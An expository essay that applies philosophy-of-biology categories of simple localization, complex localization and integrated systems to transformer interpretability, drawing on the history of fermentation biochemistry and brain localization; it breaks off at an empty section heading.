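# Simple localization, complex localization and integrated systems as categories for trained neural networks

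## Three ways a system can divide into working parts, and the parts of a transformer

Direct localization, complex localization and integrated systems are categories from the philosophy of biology for how the behavior of a whole can depend on its parts. Researchers make a direct localization (also called simple localization) when they assign a whole capacity to a single part, as the phrenologists did when they gave each mental faculty its own region of the brain. They make a complex localization when they break the capacity into different operations and assign each operation to a different part. In an integrated system, the organization of the whole determines so much of what the parts do that researchers can't understand the parts well by studying them one at a time.

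The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson developed the scheme in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) from episodes in the history of cell biology, genetics and neuroscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the book introduced mechanism as a framework for scientific discovery, with reverse engineering at its center.

Trained neural networks now pose the same problem. A neural network computes with a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets by small corrections over many examples. Because no programmer writes down the steps, nobody knows in advance how a trained network names the capital of Japan. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside such networks and report, for instance, that one component continues repeated sequences, or that a few dozen components together pick out the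 right name in a sentence. These are localization claims, and the difference between kinds of localization matters in practice. Someone who hopes to remove a dangerous capability from a model by deleting one component is assuming a simple localization. If the capability belongs to an integrated system instead, the deletion may have little effect, or it may damage many other capabilities.

Bechtel and Richardson wrote long before anyone had built a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Applying their categories to transformers therefore extends their scheme.

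### Why researchers look for parts at all

The argument for the strategy starts from the fact that people can hold only a little in their heads at once. In the book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson treat research as a search through a space of possible answers, an idea they take from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem solving. In chess, for example, a game of 60 moves with about 30 legal options at each move allows roughly 10^88 paths, too many for any player or computer to search. Players rely on heuristics, shortcuts that rule out most of the space without examining it. Scientists face a harder problem than chess players, because they often don't know what would count as a solution.

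In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski says that a heuristic is fallible, systematically biased, and efficient. The bias and the efficiency have the same source. For example, DENDRAL was an early AI program that identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements. Its designers built in rules about valence and chemical stability, so it only had to consider structures that obeyed them. This made it fast but useless for anything other than organic molecules. A heuristic goes wrong where its built-in assumption is false, so researchers can learn something about the system under study from the pattern of failures.

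Decomposition and localization are heuristics. Decomposing a system means dividing it structurally into parts or functionally into the operations that make up its task. Localizing means claiming that a particular part performs a particular operation. Researchers who start this way assume, usually without evidence, that a few operations produce the behavior, that these operations interact very little, and that any interaction is additive or follows a simple chain. Bechtel and Richardson acknowledge that researchers can find out whether the assumption was realistic only afterwards, by seeing how well it predicts what the system does.

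They use an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how much the assumption simplifies a problem. Suppose a researcher wants to predict the future makeup of a population that has ten genes with two variants each. If the genes pass to offspring independently, the researcher needs only ten numbers, one frequency for each gene. If the genes are linked, the researcher has to track combinations of variants, and there are 1,024 of those. Each additional gene adds one number if the genes are independent but doubles the number of combinations if they are linked. Researchers should therefore ignore interactions when they can, but when they can't, they may have no tractable way to begin.

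A researcher can decompose a system from the bottom up, by isolating physical parts and finding out what each one does, or from the top down, by guessing at a set of operations that could produce the behavior and then looking for parts that perform them. The top-down route can produce explanations that are elegant but wrong. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal metabolism from the chemical composition of food and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. The scheme fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later refuted it by showing that animals also synthesize substances they need. Ylikoski argues that each route needs the other, because many different mechanisms could in principle produce the same behavior, so facts about the parts are needed to narrow the choice, while someone who studies the parts with no theory of the task doesn't know what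 to look for.

A part of a network needn't be one continuous region, since a functional unit can be spread across the system. But anyone who proposes a localization is claiming that something in the system actually performs the operations. If the operations are only a convenient way to describe the whole, the localization is false, even if the description predicts the system's behavior well.

### What each category explains

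Bechtel and Richardson define direct localization as the assumption that "a single component within the system is responsible for some range of phenomena". Their examples include the claims that the posterior lobes of the brain are responsible for vision and the cell nucleus for genetic control. Researchers often start with this hypothesis because it is the simplest, but Bechtel and Richardson say it seldom survives.

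Even when a direct localization survives, it explains less than it seems to. As Ylikoski points out, it identifies what produces the effect but leaves open how. Suppose a biochemist correctly attributes all of alcoholic fermentation to one enzyme, zymase. There is now less material to search, but the whole process by which zymase turns sugar into alcohol still needs explaining.

For complex localization, the researcher must "localize a set of component functions and assume linear interaction will explain the behavior". Each part performs a smaller, more tractable operation that differs from the overall capacity, and the sequence of these operations explains how the system produces that capacity. This is the kind of explanation people usually want from a mechanism.

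How strictly to take the word "linear" is less clear. Ylikoski allows parallel processing and influences that run from later stages back to earlier ones, and says only that these make the analysis harder. He also allows one part to serve several processes. His essential requirement is that each component's function be intelligible in isolation. Bechtel and Richardson require this too, and it seems a better criterion than strict linearity, because many systems that nobody would call holistic have some branching.

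An integrated system fails that requirement because its "systemic organization is significantly involved in determining constituent functions". Subsystems may correct one another, or feedback may be part of what makes a component do what it does. For example, mitochondria, which supply a cell with most of its usable energy, descend from independent organisms. They are now so bound up with the rest of the cell's chemistry that a biologist who ignored the cell could not understand how they function. The cell is still a mechanism with parts that biologists can name and describe, but those descriptions have to mention the rest of the system.

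Direct and complex localization are hypotheses that researchers put forward, while integration is a property that a system has to some degree. A researcher can therefore propose a direct localization for a system that is in fact integrated, as has happened many times in biology. Bechtel and Richardson also describe false localization, in which the system does divide into components with separate functions, but the researcher has picked the wrong components or the wrong level of detail. False localization can be hard to distinguish from integration because the researcher's predictions fail in both cases.

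### Near decomposability

The standard account of what makes a system suitable for this kind of analysis comes from Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon asks the reader to imagine a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate fairly well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, it is nearly the same throughout the building.

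A table of interaction strengths shows the structure, here with invented numbers for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each entry is the number of degrees per hour that one cubicle gains for every degree by which the other is warmer. A zero means that the two cubicles share no wall.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
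| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large entries are in two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. With these values, a temperature difference inside a room halves about every 21 minutes, and a difference between the rooms halves about every 35 hours. So for the first few hours an engineer can study room A and ignore room B. After that, the temperature within each room is nearly uniform, so one thermometer per room is enough.

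Simon generalizes this into two propositions about nearly decomposable systems. Over a short period, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, each subsystem depends on the others only in aggregate. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door, not on which cubicle there is warm. If every 0.01 in the table were 1, cubicle A1 would exchange as much heat with B1 as with A2, differences between the rooms would vanish as fast as differences within them, and the division into rooms would no longer help predict temperatures.

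Bechtel and Richardson turn this into a scale. Aggregative systems, in which organization makes no difference to the property in question, are at one end. The philosopher William Wimsatt gave four conditions for them: the parts are interchangeable, adding or removing parts leaves the behavior qualitatively the same, the parts can be regrouped without effect, and they barely interact. Mark Povich and Carl Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* gives the example of a fluid's concentration, which stays the same when the particles are rearranged. Component systems, which are Simon's nearly decomposable ones, come next. Organization matters to what the whole does, but intrinsic factors still determine what each part does, so a researcher can study the parts separately. As organization matters more to what the parts do and intrinsic factors matter less, the system becomes integrated,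 or "minimally decomposable". Systems beyond that point don't decompose at all.

Some biological systems fall between the extremes of the scale. Baboons often forage in groups but can also forage alone, so a troop is nearly decomposable. Some flowering plants depend entirely on birds or insects for pollination, and some of those birds and insects feed on only one or a few kinds of flower, so neither partner keeps its function without the other. Wimsatt suggested measuring a system's position on the scale by comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems to the strength of interactions between them. According to Bechtel and Richardson, such a measure would estimate how wrong a researcher is likely to be when treating the parts as separate. They set no cutoff when they introduce the scale.

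The heat table doesn't fully capture integration. Room B can change the temperature of a cubicle in room A, but it can't change what the cubicle does with heat. In an integrated system, the rest of the system does change what a part does. Strong entries outside the blocks therefore suggest integration, but confirming it requires showing that the part's function changes with its surroundings.

Simon expected complex systems to be nearly decomposable, and argued for this with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. Tempus has to finish a watch in one go, because an incomplete one falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. On this view, evolution should favor systems that can form from stable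 pieces. Bechtel and Richardson accept that such systems may arise more easily, but they follow Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins in doubting that these systems remain nearly decomposable. Once parts have joined, they can specialize and adapt to one another, which makes the system less decomposable over time.

Simon's parable gives little reason to expect near decomposability in a neural network, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights together from the first step and has no finished subassemblies to start from. Levins's description of systems whose parts evolved together and "are not even obviously separable" is probably a closer match, though not an exact one. Training could still produce separable parts for some other reason, and finding out requires examining the trained network.

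A further case, beyond integrated systems, is a network without functional decomposition. Its parts interact to produce the behavior, but no part performs a recognizable step of the task. In an integrated system, a biologist can still say what each part does, as long as the description includes the context. Chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity* deals with "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, and the small neural networks of the 1980s are its natural examples. Povich and Craver make the related point that regular networks of simple nodes have no nearly decomposable level between the behavior of the whole and the activity of the individual nodes, though they still count such a network as a mechanism.

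### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's designers specify its structural parts, whereas biologists had to discover that cells have mitochondria. The open question is whether the transformer's operations correspond to those parts.

A language model of this kind works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers here are for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use because its size is manageable.

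The residual stream is the running vector, or list of numbers, that the model keeps at each position. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries. It starts out as a representation of the token and its place in the text, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so that apart from some rescaling

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

The model computes its prediction from the final vector at each position, which is a sum. The terms of this sum are not independent, because what each component adds depends on what earlier components have added, usually in a nonlinear way. A transformer is therefore further from being aggregative than the sum makes it look.

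An attention head moves information from earlier text positions to the current one. It weights each available position based on how well that position matches the head's selection criteria, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Attention heads are the only components that carry information between positions.

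An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the attention heads in each layer and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get what it adds to the stream. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrix multiplications. Its incoming weights determine which vectors activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it contributes when active. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 36,864 in total.

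Researchers also propose parts that the architecture doesn't specify. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to carry out one task together. Both are hypotheses about function that need testing.

### Ablation and activation patching

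Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what changes. In a transformer this takes a few lines of code. The researcher might set the output of one attention head to zero, or to its average over many texts, and then measure how far the probability of the correct next token falls. The choice of replacement matters because zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. If so, some of the drop comes from the unusual input rather than from losing the information the head carried.

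The name and logic of ablation come from nineteenth-century physiology, as does its main danger, which is misreading what a deficit shows. Bechtel and Richardson class ablation with poisoning experiments in biochemistry as inhibitory studies, and they repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that if removing a resistor makes a radio hum, it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum suppressor. A deficit shows that the rest of the system depended on the part, but researchers still have to work out what the part contributes when everything runs normally. Bechtel and Richardson advise combining several kinds of intervention and fully trusting the result only once there is an account of how the components work together.

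Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another to test its causal effect. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the output of one component, then runs it on "The capital of Japan is" with the saved output in place of the original. If the answer shifts from Tokyo towards Paris, the component's output carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and is used by the rest of the model. Patching usually disturbs the network less than setting a component to zero, because the model itself produced the inserted value.

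Patching most closely resembles excitatory studies in biology, in which a physiologist stimulates a region of the brain and watches the behavior. Bechtel and Richardson also warn that when stimulating a part has an effect, people are tempted to conclude that the part performs the function. This mistake is easy to demonstrate with patching. If we copy the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the final position, from the France run into the Japan run, the model will give exactly the answer it gave for France, because the prediction depends on nothing else. This does not show that the last layer stores the model's knowledge of geography.

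## Alcoholic fermentation, from one enzyme to an integrated pathway

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Between 1897 and the end of the 1930s, biochemists explained this first by a single enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction), then by a series of separate reactions, and finally by a pathway whose later reactions supply what the earlier ones need. Bechtel and Richardson discuss the case in chapter 7 of *Discovering Complexity*. The three explanations correspond to direct localization, complex localization and integration, and different evidence led to each change.

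### Zymase

Eduard Buchner refuted, more or less by accident, Louis Pasteur's view that fermentation was inseparable from the life of the yeast cell. According to Harden's *Alcoholic Fermentation* (1914), Buchner and his brother Hans were making a preparation for medical use in 1896 by grinding yeast with sand and squeezing out the juice with a hydraulic press. The juice spoiled quickly, so they added sugar as a preservative. Eduard noticed that the sugar was fermenting, although the juice contained no yeast cells.

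Buchner reported in 1897 and 1898 that yeast juice fermented four different sugars. It still did so after he treated it with chloroform, passed it through a fine filter or dried it at 30 to 35°C, but not after he heated it to 50°C. He concluded that a dissolved substance was responsible, and named it zymase. Critics replied that the juice might contain fragments of living matter. But yeast kept at 100°C for six hours can no longer grow and still yields an active juice when ground, so calling the active ingredient alive would have required a new concept of life.

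These experiments show that the contents of the cell can ferment sugar without the cell. They don't show whether this takes one enzyme or twenty, because the juice would contain all twenty. Buchner's direct localization was the further step of crediting the whole process to one enzyme. According to Bechtel's *Building Interlevel Theories*, two of his contemporaries, Neumeister and Wroblewski, argued that numerous enzymes were involved. They also claimed that these enzymes formed complex structures in the cell's living substance, and Buchner and others rejected both claims together.

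### Boiled juice and added phosphate

Arthur Harden and William Young, working in London, obtained the results that ruled out a single enzyme. They suspected that a protein-digesting enzyme in the juice was destroying zymase, and they added boiled juice hoping to slow it down. Adding an equal volume of boiled juice doubled the output of carbon dioxide. Harden attributes the increase mainly to phosphate in the boiled juice and to an unknown substance that he and Young called the co-enzyme, rather than to protection of the zymase.

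To isolate the co-enzyme, they forced fresh juice through a film of gelatin at 50 atmospheres. The film held back the large molecules, including the enzymes, and let small ones through. Neither fraction could ferment glucose by itself, but the two together were almost as active as the original juice. In one trial, a gram of the dried residue dissolved in 25 cubic centimeters of liquid gave off no gas, but it gave off 364 cubic centimeters when 25 cubic centimeters of boiled juice were added. Boiling destroys zymase, and phosphate alone did not revive the residue, so the boiled juice must have supplied something else.

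In one of Harden and Young's phosphate experiments, juice with plenty of glucose was giving off about 1.4 cubic centimeters of carbon dioxide every five minutes. When they added phosphate, the rate rose to about 9.5, then fell back to 1.4 after an hour. The extra gas came to 38 cubic centimeters, close to the 38.9 expected from one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of phosphate. A second dose of phosphate produced another 39. Phosphate therefore had to be taking part in a reaction, since there would be no reason for the amounts to match if it merely stimulated zymase.

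Harden and Young found that the phosphate ended up in hexosediphosphate, a six-carbon sugar carrying two phosphate groups. They proposed two reactions:

(1) 2 sugar + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + 2 water + hexosediphosphate

(2) hexosediphosphate + 2 water → sugar + 2 phosphate

The first reaction is fast but stops when the free phosphate runs out. After that, fermentation can go only as fast as the second reaction releases phosphate. Continually adding phosphate kept one sample at an average of 15 cubic centimeters per five minutes for an hour and a quarter, compared with its normal rate of 3.

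By 1908 biochemists had a second enzyme, which released the phosphate, as well as a co-enzyme and a small cycle. But the first equation still covered everything between sugar and alcohol in one line.

### A chain of reactions, and what it left out

Buchner himself gave up the idea of a single enzyme. With Jakob Meisenheimer, he proposed that one enzyme turns sugar into lactic acid and another turns lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide, which is about the smallest complex localization possible. The chemist Arthur Slator objected that if lactic acid were an intermediate, yeast would have to ferment it at least as fast as sugar, since otherwise the acid would accumulate. Buchner and Meisenheimer's own careful experiments confirmed that yeast doesn't ferment lactic acid at all.

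Slator's requirement became the standard test for intermediates. Pyruvic acid, a three-carbon compound, passed because yeast has an enzyme that breaks it down into acetaldehyde and carbon dioxide as fast as yeast ferments an equivalent amount of sugar. The biochemist Carl Neuberg and his co-worker Kerb fed a kilogram of pyruvic acid to 22 kilograms of yeast and obtained 241 grams more alcohol than the yeast made on its own. The acid could have yielded at most 523 grams.

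In 1914 Neuberg and Kerb proposed the scheme that most researchers accepted for the next twenty years:

1. Glucose splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, another three-carbon compound.
2. Methylglyoxal reacts with water, loses hydrogen and becomes pyruvic acid.
3. Pyruvic acid splits into acetaldehyde and carbon dioxide.
4. Acetaldehyde takes up the hydrogen from the second step and becomes alcohol.

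The sequence is a complex localization because it explains how sugar becomes alcohol, and each step is an ordinary kind of reaction that a chemist can study separately. It is not perfectly linear, because the second and fourth steps exchange hydrogen. Bechtel points out that Neuberg and Kerb had a purely chemical reason for this exchange, since every oxidation needs a matching reduction. They attached no importance to the loop as a way of organizing the process.

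The evidence for the chain came from feeding experiments and from knowing which reactions were chemically plausible. Methylglyoxal was the least well-supported intermediate, because neither yeast nor yeast juice would ferment it. Defenders of the chain answered that methylglyoxal added from outside might behave differently from methylglyoxal made inside the cell. That may have been a fair reply, but the same argument could have been used to defend lactic acid as an intermediate.

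A more serious problem was that the scheme left out phosphate. Harden and Young had washed most of the phosphate out of a yeast preparation and found that it produced only 1.5 cubic centimeters of gas. Adding a little hexosediphosphate raised this to 132.7. If phosphate were only involved in a side reaction, removing it shouldn't have almost stopped fermentation. The scheme didn't include a role for the co-enzyme either.

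Hexosediphosphate lies on the main route. This now seems obvious, but Harden and Young didn't conclude it, because hexosediphosphate fermented only slowly in their juice and so could not be an intermediate by Slator's test. Researchers had waived that test for methylglyoxal, which turned out not to be on the pathway.

### The pathway of the 1930s

The correction came mostly from research on muscle, which breaks sugar down to lactic acid by nearly the same reactions. Gustav Embden found that muscle juice produced lactic acid and phosphoric acid in equal molecular amounts, and that adding hexosediphosphate increased the yield of lactic acid. In 1933 he and his colleagues proposed that the intermediates carry phosphate through most of the pathway. In their scheme, hexosediphosphate splits into two triosephosphates, three-carbon sugars with one phosphate group each.

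Much of the evidence came from experiments with poisons. If a poison blocks one reaction in a series, the substances before the block accumulate and a chemist can identify them. Fritz Lipmann and Karl Lohmann had used fluoride this way in 1930 and obtained a phosphate compound that they could not place. Embden interpreted it as a combination of two of his intermediates. Einar Lundsgaard poisoned frog muscles with iodoacetate. They still contracted for a time without making lactic acid, while a different phosphate compound, phosphocreatine, broke down. The breakdown of sugar was therefore not the immediate source of the muscle's energy.

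In 1932 Otto Meyerhof and Lohmann proposed that adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which Meyerhof's group had just identified as a component of the co-enzyme, connects reactions by passing phosphate and energy between them. When ATP gives up one phosphate group, it becomes ADP. Another carrier, NAD, takes hydrogen from one reaction, becoming NADH, and delivers it to another. In 1937 Dorothy Needham noticed that muscle extracts made more phosphocreatine than a single ATP-producing step could account for. She predicted a second such step, then confirmed it with Pillai.

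This is the resulting account for yeast, per molecule of glucose:

| Reaction | Uses | Produces, for use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose → hexosediphosphate | 2 ATP | 2 ADP |
| Hexosediphosphate → 2 triosephosphate | – | – |
| 2 triosephosphate → 2 diphosphoglycerate | 2 NAD, 2 free phosphate | 2 NADH |
| 2 diphosphoglycerate → 2 phosphoglycerate | 2 ADP | 2 ATP |
| 2 phosphoglycerate → 2 pyruvic acid (in several steps) | 2 ADP | 2 ATP |
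| 2 pyruvic acid → 2 acetaldehyde + 2 carbon dioxide | – | – |
| 2 acetaldehyde → 2 alcohol | 2 NADH | 2 NAD |

Bechtel argues that the search for separate enzymes and intermediates would not have produced this picture by itself. Several of the key findings had already been published, but their discoverers had taken them for side-products or had not connected them. Embden and Meyerhof went beyond their data to propose a scheme for the whole process, which other researchers then used to decide where to look. Embden was partly lucky, because the phosphate released by working muscle, his initial clue, comes mostly from phosphocreatine and ATP and not from the compound he had in mind.

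### Why the pathway is more than a longer chain

In a simple chain, each reaction needs only the product of the one before it, so with enough sugar the first reaction will run regardless of what happens later. In the fermentation pathway, the first reaction also needs ATP, which later reactions make. The oxidation of triosephosphate needs NAD, and the cell has only a small stock, which the last reaction replenishes. If a poison blocks the last reaction, NAD runs out, triosephosphate is no longer oxidized, ATP production stops, and soon the first reaction stops too, even with plenty of sugar left.

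The organization also determines what a reaction contributes. The last enzyme in the pathway contributes by restoring NAD, and the alcohol it makes is waste, although someone who studied the enzyme in isolation would take the alcohol to be its contribution. Muscle restores its NAD through a different reaction, which turns pyruvic acid into lactic acid. A biochemist can only see that the two reactions do the same job by looking at the rest of the pathway, which is why the pathway counts as an integrated system.

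The pathway also explains Harden and Young's first equation. Fermenting one molecule of glucose takes up two free phosphates and yields a net two ATP. A living cell uses this ATP for growth and other work, which turns it back into ADP and phosphate. If the juice has lost the enzymes that do this, the only remaining use for the two ATP is to convert a second molecule of glucose into hexosediphosphate. Together, the two processes turn two molecules of sugar and two of phosphate into two of alcohol, two of carbon dioxide, two of water and one of hexosediphosphate. The hexosediphosphate then accumulates because there is too little ADP to accept its phosphate. It failed Slator's test because the juice lacked the enzymes that use ATP, and Bechtel likewise blames the loss of crucial enzymes during extraction.

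A yeast mutant shows how much fermentation can depend on regulation. In *Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel describes how the pathway's early products normally lead to the formation of trehalose 6-phosphate, which inhibits the enzyme that adds the first phosphate to glucose. In a mutant without this inhibition, the early reactions keep consuming ATP, and the cells fail to grow on plentiful glucose even though the rest of the pathway is intact.

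### Whether near decomposability is the right test

In *Decomposing complexity*, a London School of Economics thesis that Bechtel helped to supervise, White (2016) argues that near decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity for biochemical pathways. Bechtel and Richardson took the idea of near decomposability from Simon. White says that biochemists who study isolated parts to explain a whole pathway assume "causal law modularity", meaning that the laws that govern a part in isolation still hold when the part is in the pathway. He thinks Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback and nonlinearity cause.

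The simplest rate law for an enzyme helps to show what is at stake:

rate = V × S / (K + S)

S is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme acts on, V is the enzyme's maximum rate, and K is the concentration at which the rate is half that maximum. If V is 10 and K is 2, the rate is 5 when S is 2 and 8 when S is 8. The rest of the pathway may raise S from 2 to 8, which changes the rate but not the law. A biochemist who has measured the laws for all the enzymes can combine them to compute the behavior of the whole pathway, including feedback. Strong interactions make this calculation harder without making the measurements wrong. But if V or K differs between the test tube and the cell, the calculation may fail even when the interactions are weak.

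White seems right that shared ATP and NAD don't by themselves prevent anyone from learning about the enzymes one at a time. But near decomposability still matters for predicting what one enzyme will do while ignoring the others, and the pathway isn't nearly decomposable. Metabolic control analysis is one way to measure how much the pathway depends on each enzyme. It calculates the percentage change in the pathway's steady output when the amount of one enzyme rises by 1%. In the standard theory these percentages add up to 1 across all the enzymes, so an enzyme's share of control can fall because a different enzyme has changed. Its share therefore can't be found by measuring the enzyme in isolation. Bruggeman, Westerhoff and Boogerd (2002), in *BioComplexity*, use this kind of analysis to argue that a mechanistic explanation of living systems needs several theories, both within and between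 levels.

The two sides are also closer than they first appear. White himself concludes that the laws of pathways are highly sensitive to context, and that decomposition may often be unwarranted for that reason. For example, trehalose 6-phosphate inhibits one of the enzymes, so a biochemist who measured that enzyme with only glucose and ATP in the tube would overestimate its rate in the cell. One could say that the law changes with context, or that the measured law was incomplete and needs an extra term for the inhibitor. The second description preserves causal law modularity, but that experiment could not have shown which term to add.

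## Localizing functions in the brain, from Gall to the visual cortex

Biochemists got from zymase to the full fermentation pathway in about forty years. Brain researchers have worked on the same kind of problem since the 1790s and still disagree about how separate the brain's parts are. Like Buchner, they started with direct localizations. But they had no agreed list of the mind's capacities, whereas everyone knew what fermentation was, so they could divide up the mind incorrectly as well as the brain.

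### Gall's faculties

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, held that the mind consists of many independent faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. He eventually listed 27, including verbal memory, destructiveness and physical love. His collaborator Johann Spurzheim lengthened the list and named the theory phrenology. According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Joseph Gall*, the first faculty was verbal memory, which Gall inferred from schoolmates with protruding eyes.

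To reason from people's eyes to their brains, Gall needed several assumptions, including that a stronger faculty had a larger organ and that the skull followed the shape of the brain underneath. He could then feel people's heads and match the bumps to their talents. He looked for extreme cases, such as criminals, the insane and people of great ability. Van Wyhe (2002) describes collecting facts before drawing general conclusions as a permanent theme of Gall's practice and rhetoric.

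Gall collected a lot of facts, but he chose them badly. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a certain bump, that 100 have an excellent memory, and that the two are unrelated. About ten people will have both by chance. Someone who looks for people with both will find those ten and be impressed. To test whether the two are related, he would also have to count the 90 people with the bump and an ordinary memory, and the 90 with an excellent memory and no bump.

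Better sampling would have solved only part of the problem. If Gall had found no correlation, he could have blamed the location of the organ, the fit between skull and brain, or the assumption that bigger organs are stronger. Verbal memory might also not be a single faculty, and he could not have discovered that by measuring skulls. Gall didn't expect to use anatomy to correct his list either. He wrote in 1825 that "brain anatomy has served only to confirm physiological discoveries", meaning his discoveries about function.

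As Young defines phrenology in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, it failed in two separate ways. Psychologists have given up the faculties into which it divided the mind, a failure of decomposition, and neurologists have refuted its claims about where those faculties are in the brain, a failure of localization. The more general idea that different regions of the brain do different things survived both failures.

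### Flourens and the undivided cerebrum

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals, mostly birds, and observed which abilities they lost. According to Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Flourens distinguished the functions of the brain stem, the cerebellum and the cerebrum. But he found no special regions within the cerebrum for perception, memory or problem solving. The animals lost abilities in proportion to how much tissue he removed, and he concluded that the cerebrum acts as a whole.

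Flourens therefore assigned separate functions to the large parts of the brain and was a holist only about the cerebrum. His holism was also partly a result of his surgical method. According to W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, he removed progressively deeper slices of cortex, the outer layer of the cerebrum, and even a shallow slice probably interfered with many regions at once. Gall immediately objected that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once, weakens them all". If a slice runs across ten specialized areas, it damages all ten a little, and a deeper slice damages them more. The animal then declines gradually and generally, as it would if the cerebrum had no specialized areas.

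Bechtel and Richardson discuss Flourens in the chapter of *Discovering Complexity* on the rejection of mechanism, alongside the vitalists, who thought living processes couldn't be explained mechanically. Bechtel and Richardson think that people who give up on decomposition settle for descriptions. The rule that an animal loses more function when more brain tissue is removed is a good example. It predicts the size of a deficit, but it doesn't explain how a pigeon remembers anything, and it suggests few further experiments besides removing a different amount of tissue.

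I think this is fair as a judgment about research strategy, though it isn't evidence that the cerebrum divides into parts.

If the cerebrum did work as a single unit, a rule of this kind might be most of what researchers could learn from lesions. The critics of mechanism were also often right that the mechanisms their opponents proposed were too crude.

### Broca, Wernicke and language

After Gall's cranial bumps had fallen into disrepute, localization returned through the study of patients who had lost their speech. *The birth of localization theory* (2010) credits this advance to three French physicians, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, Ernest Aubertin and Paul Broca. In 1861 Broca examined the brain of a patient named Leborgne, known as Tan after almost the only syllable he could say. W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived* describes egg-sized damage in the left frontal lobe, centered very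 close to where Gall had placed verbal memory.

The damage was large, and Leborgne had other symptoms besides losing speech. To connect speech with one spot, Broca had to suppose that the disease had started at the center of the damaged area and spread outwards, producing the other symptoms later. This was likely, but he couldn't prove it from a brain he saw only after death. He also couldn't make lesions in people as Flourens had in birds, and few patients with speech deficits had autopsies, so he reserved judgment until he found more cases.

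Broca's claim was a direct localization of articulate speech. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke made it part of a complex localization. He described patients who had damage further back on the left side and spoke fluently, but often used the wrong words and had trouble understanding others. Wernicke proposed that the rear area stores the sounds of words, that Broca's area stores the movements for saying them, and that a pathway connects the two. On his account, repeating a word takes at least two operations, one to recognize its sound and one to produce the matching movements.

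This division implied that a patient whose lesion cut the pathway but spared both areas would still understand speech and talk fluently, but would choose wrong words, because the stored sounds could no longer guide the movements. This prediction could not have come from considering either area alone, and a direct localization of language cannot account for such a patient. Wernicke's scheme was still simple, and each of its operations still needed explaining, but it described how the parts might work together.

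Other researchers soon localized functions with different methods. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied mild electrical currents to the cortex of dogs and made particular muscles contract. In 1881 Hermann Munk reported that damage to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, disrupted vision in several species. Bechtel says that after this, rejecting all localization in the cortex was no longer plausible.

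### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley accepted that the cortex has areas for basic sensation and movement, but he doubted that learning and memory had specific locations. From the 1920s on, he trained rats in mazes, destroyed different amounts of cortex in different places, and counted their errors. Rats with larger lesions made more errors, especially in difficult mazes, and the location of the lesion seemed to matter much less. Lashley called this principle mass action. It holds that performance falls in proportion to the amount of cortex lost outside the primary sensory and motor areas, whichever part is lost.

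The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by several senses, so a larger lesion may deprive it of more of them. This explanation fits Lashley's results. Suppose that three areas of equal size handle sight, smell and touch, and that a rat makes ten extra errors after losing any one of them and twenty after losing any two. The number of extra errors is then proportional to the amount of tissue removed, even though each area has a different function. An experimenter could reveal the separate functions by testing rats in the dark, where removing the area for sight should add no errors.

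Lashley had a good reply. In 1943 he reported that destroying the visual cortex of rats that were already blind also made them lose a maze habit, so the lesion must have removed something other than sight. But it could still have removed a specific operation, such as keeping track of position, rather than part of a general capacity for learning.

Part of the trouble was that Lashley counted errors. An error count doesn't distinguish a rat that has forgotten a turn from one that can't detect it, so the total could hardly reveal specific deficits. According to Bechtel, lesion studies helped answer Lashley, but further progress depended heavily on recording the electrical activity of single neurons while an animal looked at different things.

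### The wrong function and too large a function

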